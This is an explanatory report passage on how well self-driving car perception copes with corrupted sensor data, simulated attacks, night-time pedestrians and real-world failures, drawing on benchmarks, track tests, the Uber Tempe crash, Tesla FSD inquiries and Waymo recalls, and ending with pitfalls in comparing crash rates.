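The mean is 89%, so the model looks slightly better than the reference, even though it makes a fifth more errors under noise. The mean also weights every corruption equally, regardless of how often a car would encounter it.

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) tested detectors on images with the same 15 corruptions, including street scenes. Its rules prohibited training models on these corruptions, because the purpose was to measure how models cope with corruptions they hadn't seen.

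### Corrupted camera and lidar data

Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, extended the idea to lidar. They degraded public recordings of real drives in up to 27 ways, altering the images, the lidar points or both. One of their benchmarks, nuScenes-C, uses recordings from six cameras and a lidar, while another, KITTI-C, covers only the view ahead. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, ran the same tests on a newer fused model, RoboDistill.

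The table gives mean average precision on nuScenes-C, averaged over the five severities. The score rises as a model finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones, and 100 is perfect.

| Corruption | Camera only (BEVFormer) | Lidar only (CenterPoint) | Fused (BEVFusion) | Fused (RoboDistill, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 59.3 | 68.5 | 70.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 62.8 | 69.0 |
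| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 | 66.1 | 68.8 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 54.1 | 68.0 |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 64.4 | 68.6 |
| Motion blur in the camera | 19.8 | – | 64.7 | 68.9 |
| Lidar loses part of its view | – | 20.8 | 27.2 | 47.3 |
| Lidar wrongly corrected for the car's movement | – | 11.0 | 27.6 | 48.3 |
| One sensor's data arrives late | – | – | 49.0 | 59.9 |

Simulated snow lowered the camera-only model's score by 86% and the lidar-only model's by 6%. Over all the corruptions that applied to each model, the average loss was 45% for the camera-only model, 16% for the lidar-only model and 11% for BEVFusion. Cameras were also the worst affected in the Swiss weather tests, so the ranking is probably right, even if the exact losses depend on how the researchers simulated the snow.

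The car's own movement caused more trouble for lidar. The car moves while the lidar completes a sweep, so software has to shift the points to where they would have been if the car had stood still. Human drivers have no comparable problem. When Dong and colleagues added small errors to the car's estimated position and direction, the object detector CenterPoint lost 81% of its score.

The fused model lost about 60% of its score in the same test, despite having undamaged camera images, because it had learnt to depend on lidar for distance. Another fused model, FUTR3D, relies less on lidar and more on the cameras. It did better with this fault, scoring 31.9, but lost 13% of its score when the researchers added noise to the images, compared with 5% for BEVFusion.

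Fusion even made results worse in fog on KITTI-C. The fused model Focals Conv scored slightly higher than the best lidar-only model in clear conditions (85.9 against 84.4), but much lower in fog (44.6 against 79.5). Dong and colleagues point out that fog damages both of a fused model's inputs at once. They also suggest that models did better in bad weather on nuScenes-C because the nuScenes recordings include bad weather, such as rain.

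*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) degraded the camera images but left the lidar data intact. With both sensors, BEVFusion usually still did better than with lidar alone. But in simulated darkness, adding the camera images lowered its overall detection score from 0.693 to 0.679. Switching the camera off would have helped slightly, but the software would have to detect when to do it.

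### Practising for the test

Newer models lose less of their score on corrupted data, though the improvement can be small. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports that the lighter version of its fused model loses an average of 6.7 points on nuScenes-C, or about 10% of its score, compared with 11% for BEVFusion. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) provides a tool that adds further corruptions to the nuScenes recordings, so researchers can test fused models on more than one set of corruptions.

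RoboDistill's results look much better, but Song and colleagues trained its image network on the same types of corruption used in the test, which breaks the condition set in 2019. In KITTI-C's simulated rain, the model scored 56.8 with a general-purpose image network and 86.8 with one trained further on driving images and the benchmark's corruptions. Because the driving images and corruptions were added together, we can't tell how much of the gain came from training on the corruptions.

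A camera-only version of RoboDistill lost 2 points in simulated snow, where BEVFormer had lost 36. So the camera images still contained most of the information a detector needs, but the older model had not learnt to use it. This robustness may not carry over to real snow, since the networks in the Tübingen experiments handled only the distortions they had trained on.

The largest version of RoboDistill is also slow. It processes three frames per second on a powerful data-centre chip, and at that rate a car driving at 50 km/h travels 4.6 m between frames.

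No people took these benchmarks, so they can't be used to compare models with drivers. The severity levels also have no physical units. Level 3 snow doesn't correspond to a rate of snowfall or a visibility in metres, so nobody can match it to a road on which drivers have been timed. Dong and colleagues note that real recordings of bad weather usually come from different cities, cars and sensors, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the weather. They report that models' results in their simulated weather were consistent with results on real data.

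### When an error changes what the car sees next

All these tests are open-loop, meaning that the software's output doesn't affect the next frame. In closed-loop testing, the software steers a simulated car, so its errors change what it sees next. If the car drifts to the left, its cameras show the road from an unusual angle, which makes another error more likely. The software can also recover from an error, for instance by detecting a pedestrian one frame late but still stopping in time.

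Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested two driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the open-source simulator CARLA. Both programs use cameras and lidar, but the researchers degraded only the camera images, in three ways that imitate known attacks. They added blur, which an attacker could cause by using sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser; coloured stripes like those from electromagnetic interference; and faint digital patterns that make detectors report objects that aren't there.

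The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian and two vehicles scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 18.

Without interference, Transfuser scored 100. With blur in every frame, it completed 65% of the route, had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and scored 0.13. It scored 18 with blur in every fourth frame and 36 with blur in every eleventh frame, about twice a second. The score of 36 is much worse than one would expect from an open-loop test, since ten out of eleven frames had no blur and the lidar worked throughout.

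The other results are too uneven to support firm conclusions. Transfuser scored 23 with the faint patterns in every frame but 1 with the same patterns in every fourth frame. Interfuser scored only 74 without interference, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but it scored a perfect 100 in three of the nine settings with coloured stripes. Stripes don't improve driving, so chance must explain much of this. The test used a single 1.1 km route, and the scores seem to come from one run per setting. Sahu and colleagues note that a slight change in one control action can alter the rest of a run. The effect of continuous blur is probably real, because it was so large for both programs, but the "up to 99%" fall in their abstract describes the worst case.

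They attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, a set of rules that can override the network. That fits what carmakers say about separate safety checks. But the controller's caution also caused needless stops, as the unfinished route shows.

The team's attack detector, also called AD², checks for inconsistencies among three overlapping camera views and between those views and the previous frame. It classified all 4,450 test examples correctly. The test route was new to the detector, but it had trained on the same three kinds of interference, produced by the same software. An unfamiliar attack or an attacker who knew about the detector would be a harder test.

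### Simulated pedestrians who behave like people

The outcome of a perception error depends partly on how other people react. A pedestrian who notices that a car isn't slowing down may wait, but the standard pedestrian in the CARLA simulator walks towards its destination with only simple collision avoidance. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a model of how people perceive, decide and move. The simulated pedestrians differ from one another, and the same pedestrian doesn't always make the same choice.

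In the CARLA driving simulator, a car approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h with one pedestrian nearby. The car hit several of the standard pedestrians but none of the human-like ones. About 10% of the human-like pedestrians crossed in front of the car when it was 6 seconds away, and nearly all did when it was 18 seconds away. Real pedestrians also cross more often when the car is further away. The standard pedestrians showed no clear trend, and they made CARLA's basic driving program brake hard in over 80% of runs at 6 seconds.

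The researchers then looked for dangerous encounters between the car and 100 simulated pedestrians. For eight of them, the car and the pedestrian passed through the same spot less than 1.5 seconds apart. They used these cases to choose how far from a pedestrian the car should start an emergency stop, and compared the result with settings based on other pedestrians.

| How the team chose the braking distance | Smallest gap | Runs with hard braking | Average delay to the car |
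|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's default | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Dangerous human-like cases | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random human-like cases | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| An exaggerated jaywalker | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

The jaywalker darts out, freezes or turns back, and a car tuned to it brakes too early for everyone else. But the study tested all four settings on the same 100 individuals, including the eight used to tune the setting in the second row, which gives that setting an advantage. The driving program was also very basic and lacked normal yielding behaviour. The study makes a good case for using realistic pedestrians but doesn't show how a commercial car would respond to them.

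### The gap between simulated and real sensors

Simulated sensor data is usually cleaner than real data. A simulated camera may not reproduce the glare, flicker or dirt that affects a real one, and a simulated lidar may return neat points from the wet or black surfaces that left holes in the Swiss point clouds. A program can therefore do well in a simulator and badly on a road. A network trained on real images may also fail on simulated scenes that it would handle on a road, because the simulated images look artificial.

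Simulation can also differ from real driving in its timing. In the AD² experiments, the simulator advanced in steps of 0.05 seconds and waited for the program's output before each one. A program as slow as the largest RoboDistill would therefore have driven just as well as a fast one, which it couldn't do on a real road.

Simulators are still the only practical place to repeat a near-collision thousands of times. Their findings are most convincing when engineers repeat some of the runs on a test track and get similar results.

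### Reflective clothing on the test track

The clearest test-track example of people and cars perceiving the road differently comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. All three cars had cameras, and two also had radar.

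The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Earlier research had found that such strips help drivers recognise a person at night, because the points of light move like a person walking.

The Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow down for the dummy with the strips under any street lighting, though both slowed in at least some trials when it wore plain black. The Honda also did not slow for the reflective jacket, while the Mazda slowed by 53% to 62%. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all of its 53 trials except one with the strips. Overall, the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its trials and the Mazda in 88%.

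Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars may have treated the strips as separate pieces rather than as one human outline. This is plausible, but they couldn't look inside the software. The result resembles that of the experiments with mismatched textures, where older networks relied on details more than outlines.

Brighter street lighting didn't reliably help either. It raised the Mazda's average speed reduction from 30% to 84% when the dummy wore black, but made little difference when the dummy wore white.

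Three cars can't represent the market, and the researchers did no statistical tests. They also didn't test human drivers with the same dummy, so the human side of the comparison comes from other studies. The Subaru's results show that the failure isn't inherent in cameras or automatic braking. Kidd and Spivey warn that testing bodies all use dummies built to one specification, which may encourage carmakers to design systems that recognise the dummy and little else.

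Pedestrian braking systems cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). Kidd and Spivey add that earlier research found no such benefit on unlit roads at night.

Kidd and Spivey left open whether the results would differ if the strips were on bright fluorescent cloth, as road workers wear, instead of black. In a similar test for *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), the American Automobile Association drove four 2024 and 2025 models at 40 km/h towards a dummy in the highest class of US safety clothing. By day, the cars avoided it 95% of the time. At night, the clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car. Fluorescent cloth therefore doesn't solve the problem for at least some systems.

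In the same tests, the cars avoided a collision 60% of the time at night when the dummy wore ordinary clothes, up from 0% in AAA's comparable tests in 2019.

### Simulated rain

AAA's *Rained Out* reports that in rain tests, cars with automatic braking hit a stopped vehicle in 33% of runs at 35 mph, and cars with lane-keeping assistance left their lane in 69% of runs. The collision rate at 25 mph was 17%, according to Michigan Business Network's *Rained Out* (2021).

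The rain came from a nozzle above the windscreen, and CarPro notes that the water never reached the road. The test therefore measured only how wet glass affects the camera. It left out the shine of a wet road, hidden lane markings and longer stopping distances, so real rain could be worse. Modern cameras may do better than those of 2021. Nobody tested how well people drove with the same spray on the windscreen.

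### The painted wall

In March 2025, the engineer and YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y at a polystyrene wall painted to look like the road behind it. The Tesla went through the wall, while a test car with lidar stopped. The lidar result makes physical sense, because a lidar measures a flat surface whatever is painted on it.

The video is a weak comparison of two kinds of car. Rober used Autopilot rather than Tesla's more advanced driving software, and the footage seemed to show Autopilot switching off just before the impact. Luminar, which made lidars, supplied the other car. Rober showed one edited result without saying how many attempts he made. When another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with the more advanced software, an older Model Y failed to stop for the wall, but a Cybertruck with newer hardware stopped. A camera-only car can evidently detect such a wall, though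 one success doesn't show how reliably.

The wall test didn't include human drivers. A person might notice the wall's edges, or that the painted road doesn't shift as the car gets closer, but at speed and in poor light some drivers might hit it too. Painted walls across roads are rare, so the test has little bearing on ordinary risk. Kidd and Spivey's dummy is much more like what cars regularly encounter at night.

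### What standards and rules require

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works poorly in low sun. It requires makers to identify the conditions that trigger such failures, test them, and look for dangerous situations nobody has thought of. It doesn't set a pass mark for perception. It also excludes cybersecurity threats, so it covers a leaf that happens to hide part of a stop sign but not the same leaf placed there by an attacker.

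ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for systems that use machine learning. Makers should define what the AI has to achieve, show that the training data suits the task, and keep monitoring the system in use. Again, each maker has to choose and justify its own targets.

Attacks come under the cybersecurity rules. Gao reviewed four of them in *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority: UN Regulations 155 and 157, the standard ISO/SAE 21434, and the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles. Gao found that all four deal with security in general terms, but none adequately covers inputs designed to fool perception. The thesis is a few years old, and regulators may have amended these texts since.

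The EU has required intelligent speed assistance in every new car sold since July 2024. The system works out the speed limit from signs, a map or both, and warns a driver who exceeds it. In the approval test on public roads, the car has to show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance. Being wrong for the other 10% may be tolerable for a warning the driver can ignore, but not for a driverless car. UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance, also requires systems to work out the speed limit and display it. Neither rule includes a test with deliberately altered signs.

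Euro NCAP rates new cars for buyers. Its ratings have no legal force, but carmakers compete for its stars. The 2026 protocols divide the rating into safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. Cars earn credit for accurate speed-limit information and for braking in time for test dummies, by day and at night.

In 2024 the US regulator NHTSA issued a rule that gives carmakers until September 2029 to make new cars brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians, including in the dark. In two tests for false alarms, the car must not brake hard for a steel plate in the road or when it passes between two parked cars. The rule uses a standard dummy, so a car that fails to detect people wearing reflective strips could still comply.

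Two of the texts Gao reviewed include a human baseline. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, compares the car with a "competent and careful" driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. But this formula describes the driver's reactions and assumes that the driver sees the other vehicle. Under the EU regulation, makers must consider accident data and the performance of carefully driven cars. None of these rules and standards requires a perception system to recognise signs or pedestrians as well as people do under the same conditions.

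### How many clean trials are enough

If a car fails in a proportion p of trials, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough clean trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The exact number is 2,995. At ten minutes each, these trials would take about 500 hours, and they would cover only one dummy in one outfit on one kind of road.

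Track tests fall far short of this. Kidd and Spivey stopped testing a condition once a car had slowed almost to a stop in two consecutive trials. At 95% confidence, two successful trials rule out only failure rates above 78%. (The 3/n approximation doesn't work for so few trials.) Their results are useful for identifying a system that always fails, but they can't show that a system is safe.

The AD² detector raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal examples. By the rule of three, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 in 593. At 20 frames per second, that would be one false alarm about every 30 seconds.

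The calculation assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the car will meet and that the software stays the same. It does not cover attackers, who search for the rare pattern that works. For ordinary driving, the EU regulation gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing that a car meets it would take 30 million hours without a death, or about four years for a fleet of 1,000 cars driving 20 hours a day.

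## The record of vehicles on public roads

Waymo's 200 million driverless miles come to about 10 million hours at an average of 20 mph, so public roads are starting to supply evidence on a scale that no test track could. This evidence also shows what the whole car did. Driverless cars keep logs that have no equivalent for a human driver, and after a crash investigators can sometimes use them to tell whether the car failed to detect something, detected it but predicted its movement wrongly, or made a bad decision with good information.

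### A woman with a bicycle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the system's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it logged no sensor fault.

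| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
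| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors worked. Radar detected the pedestrian from about 107 m away, while the car was still coming out of a bend. The NTSB thought even an attentive driver might not have noticed her then, because drivers in a bend seldom look outside their lane.

Each time Uber's software changed its label for the woman, it ignored where she had been and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't work out which way she was moving. It assumed that an unknown object was standing still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber hadn't designed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met people crossing that way.

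A driver who saw her moving steadily from left to right towards the car's lane would have had reason enough to brake, without first deciding whether the object was a cyclist, a pedestrian or a shopping trolley.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms. Even after that, the software didn't brake hard, because its rules allowed emergency braking only if it would prevent the collision entirely. The car hit her at 63 km/h. If it had braked at its limit of 7 m/s² as soon as the software detected the emergency, and the brakes had responded instantly, the impact speed would have been about 30 km/h.

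Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to deal with such cases. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. Attentive drivers took 1.5 seconds in the studies that MIT News cited, so even a good driver would have had little time to spare.

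Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

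This was a prototype from 2018, and its faults are weak evidence about current cars. But few public records show so clearly how a car can detect a person before a driver would and still fail to recognize that she is crossing the road.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, despite its name. The US regulator, NHTSA, opened its inquiry into FSD in October 2024 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which covered about 2.4 million cars. By the time NHTSA closed this first stage of the inquiry, it had counted nine crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian.

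In March 2026 the agency upgraded its inquiry to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall. NHTSA (2026) is examining whether FSD can detect that poor visibility has degraded its performance and alert the driver in time. The analysis covers 3.2 million cars, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, which quotes the agency's finding that FSD either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave its alert too late for the driver to react. In each of the additional crashes that Tesla's answers revealed, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

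In these cases, the system detected neither the vehicle nor its own loss of vision. A driver dazzled by a low sun notices at once, though not every driver slows down. A camera keeps producing images in glare, and the network keeps processing them. If the network finds no vehicles, its output looks the same as on an empty road, so engineers have to add a separate check on whether the image is good enough to trust.

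Tesla updated that check after the fatal crash. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, and that NHTSA was looking at six more crashes for a possible link. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reported crashes.

NHTSA asked Tesla for more evidence in a letter sent on 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Electrek, one request is for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", by 12 August. Tesla stopped fitting radar in 2021. The document's title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but a title is weak evidence, and the contents are not yet public.

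Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reported that the inquiry was still under way in October 2026. That month a Tesla drove through a motorway closure marked with cones, flares and emergency lights in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators hadn't confirmed that FSD was on, so the crash can't yet count as a perception failure.

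Nobody has published how many miles FSD drives in fog, so nine crashes among 3.2 million cars can't show whether it does worse in fog than people do. But the crashes do reveal a weakness in relying on the driver to supervise the system. Glare that blinds the camera may also dazzle the driver, so both can fail at the same moment.

According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a separate inquiry concerning traffic lights began with 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that FSD misidentified the signal, and others that it didn't stop fully. Misidentifying a signal is a perception error, but a car could fail to stop fully even if it had read the light correctly.

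False detections seem to have done less harm. In July 2026 the agency closed a four-year inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The harm may be lower partly because a driver can override needless braking with the accelerator.

### What Waymo's recalls were for

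A recall of a driverless taxi is usually a software update, and the company often installs it before filing the paperwork. The explanations below come from filings that Waymo wrote itself.

| Filed | Cars | What they did | Where the failure lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Hit a pickup on tow | Prediction |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole | Rating of a detected object, and the map |
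| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates and chains | Detection or response |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Decision, after a change to prediction |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water, then drove in | Decision |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered motorway construction zones | Detection and decision |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes; disregarded police hand signals | Not yet clear |

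NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes two Waymo cars hitting the same pickup in Phoenix, several minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and it stuck out into the next lane. The first Waymo car hit it after wrongly predicting how it would move. Most drivers would see the tow truck and understand that the pickup had to follow it.

The pole stood in an alley, also in Phoenix, and the car struck it while pulling over. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide. The map lacked a hard road edge between the pole and the driveable surface, the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score", the pole was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. The filing doesn't define the score, but it presumably estimates how much harm a collision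 would do. Without some such estimate, a car would brake for every plastic bag. *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a blog post, reasonably asks how a low score for utility poles, which are common, got through peer review, simulation and road testing.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo describes 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which caused an injury. Waymo attributes the collisions to how the car detected the object or how it responded, but doesn't say which applied to each crash. Chains are hard for lidar to detect because they are thin. A chain 1 cm thick spans only 0.03° at 20 m, less than a third of the angular resolution that Schoettle gave as typical for lidar in 2017. A driver may not see the chain either, but can often guess from the posts that something hangs between them.

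Waymo's school bus violations show that a car can perceive a scene and still misjudge it. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the federal investigation followed video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus in Atlanta. US drivers must generally stay stopped while the bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, then drove on because their software determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The feature for clearing the path was older, but the fault appeared only after an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, but usually through impatience or inattention rather than to make way for the bus.

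The flood recall followed a similar pattern. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes an empty car that detected potentially impassable water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and carried on. The flood swept it away, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. A few weeks later another Waymo blocked a street in Austin, apparently because of water that drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble. People also struggle to judge water's depth from its surface, and drivers regularly die in floods.

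Construction zones caused more lasting trouble. In six events in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to the cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June.

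In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The state said that three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame and that another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo uses an officer directing traffic as its example of what its vision-language model is for, so the model either missed the gesture or had too little influence on the car.

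Waymo's cars also caused gridlock by stopping in traffic during power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*.

In at least four of the seven rows, the cars detected the relevant object but then rated it, predicted its movement or responded to it wrongly. Better sensors would have done little to prevent those errors. But the table isn't a fair sample of all errors, because a missed detection that harms nobody may never lead to a recall.

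### Signs on shirts and lights on lorries

Cars also misread ordinary objects without any attacker. The best-known cases come from videos that owners and bystanders posted online. In 2020 Burger King based an advertisement on footage of a Tesla mistaking one of its restaurant signs for a stop sign. In 2021 a Tesla owner filmed his car treating a low yellow moon as an amber traffic light, and another filmed a display filling with traffic lights as the car followed a lorry carrying switched-off ones. In 2024 a man wearing a T-shirt printed with a stop sign stood at the roadside and filmed Waymo cars stopping for him.

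The car that took the moon for a traffic light misclassified what it saw. In the other cases, the software correctly identified the real traffic lights on the lorry and the reasonably accurate picture of a stop sign on the shirt, but wrongly treated them as controlling traffic. Drivers use context to rule such things out, usually without noticing.

These videos don't show how often the errors happen, and people don't post the thousands of drives on which the moon caused no error. The T-shirt video is the weakest evidence, because a cautious car might slow for anyone standing that close to the road.

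There appears to be no public record of anyone using an altered sign to attack a car in ordinary traffic. The demonstrations on real cars took place in car parks, on closed roads or with researchers at the wheel, and neither the Tempe investigation nor any of Waymo's recall filings lists an altered sign as a cause. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because if a sticker made a car miss a stop sign, the police would probably record only that the car had failed to stop, and perhaps nobody would examine the sign.

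People who want to disrupt driverless cars have found easier ways than altering traffic signs. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

### Comparing crash rates

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by exposure, which is the distance driven. Both numbers are harder to establish than they seem.

In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (*Nature Communications*, 2024), Abdel-Aty and Ding compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles, matching crashes that happened in similar circumstances. Their crash records did not include distance driven. They concluded that automated vehicles were less likely than human-driven ones to crash in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98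 times as likely when turning.

These figures compare crashes with other crashes, so they can't show the risk per mile, although news reports often repeat them as if they did. Suppose people and driverless cars each drive a million miles, with the same share of those miles at dusk. People have 50 crashes, 4 of them at dusk, and the driverless cars have 20, also with 4 at dusk. The odds that a crash happened at dusk are 4 to 46 for people and 4 to 16 for the driverless cars, which makes the odds ratio 2.9. Yet both groups had the same number of crashes per mile at dusk, and the ratio is high only because the driverless cars had fewer crashes at other times.

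Without mileage data, the dusk result could mean that automated cars are worse at dusk, or only that their advantage shrinks then. Low sun and fading light degrade camera images, so a real weakness is plausible. But few crashes happen at dawn or dusk, which makes the estimate less certain, and the data predate most of today's driverless driving. The missing mileage also means that the study's favourable results can't establish that automated cars crash less.

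Waymo compares its cars with human drivers by crashes per mile. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* written mostly by Waymo employees, reports that the company's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same areas. They also had 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. Newer Waymo figures, based on 170 million miles, show its cars to be 13 times safer than people in crashes involving pedestrians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). That is equivalent to 92% fewer crashes, so the advantage for pedestrians stayed the same as the mileage tripled.

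City streets have more crashes per mile than motorways, and a downtown evening has more than a suburban morning, so comparing a city taxi with the national average would make the taxi look less safe than it is. To match conditions, Kusano and colleagues used crash data from the areas where Waymo operates and weighted them by where its cars drive. They covered only surface streets, so their results don't extend to the freeways where Waymo has had its recent trouble.

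Reporting thresholds can distort a comparison even more. Operators of driverless cars must tell the federal regulator about crashes that most people would never report, such as a scrape in a car park. The regulator has estimated that people don't tell the police about roughly 60% of property-damage crashes and roughly a third of injury crashes. Suppose people have 10 minor crashes per million miles and the police record 4, while driverless cars have 6 and the company reports them all. The driverless cars then appear to crash 50% more often, although they crash 40% less often.

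Researchers can correct the human figures for missing reports, but the correction is itself an estimate. This uncertainty matters little for Waymo's pedestrian figure. If a third of the injury crashes in the human benchmark came from such a correction, removing them would lower the human rate from 13 times Waymo's to about 9 times. Counting only severe crashes, such as those that set off an airbag, avoids most of the underreporting but leaves fewer crashes to compare.

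Insurance claims offer another check, because they depend on someone seeking compensation rather than on police reports. In a 2024 study of 25.3 million miles, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. The data on human drivers came from Swiss Re's own claims records, which makes the result somewhat more independent.

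Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's death rate with that of human drivers. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so two or three deaths would be expected if average drivers covered the distance Waymo has. One death more or fewer would greatly change the result.

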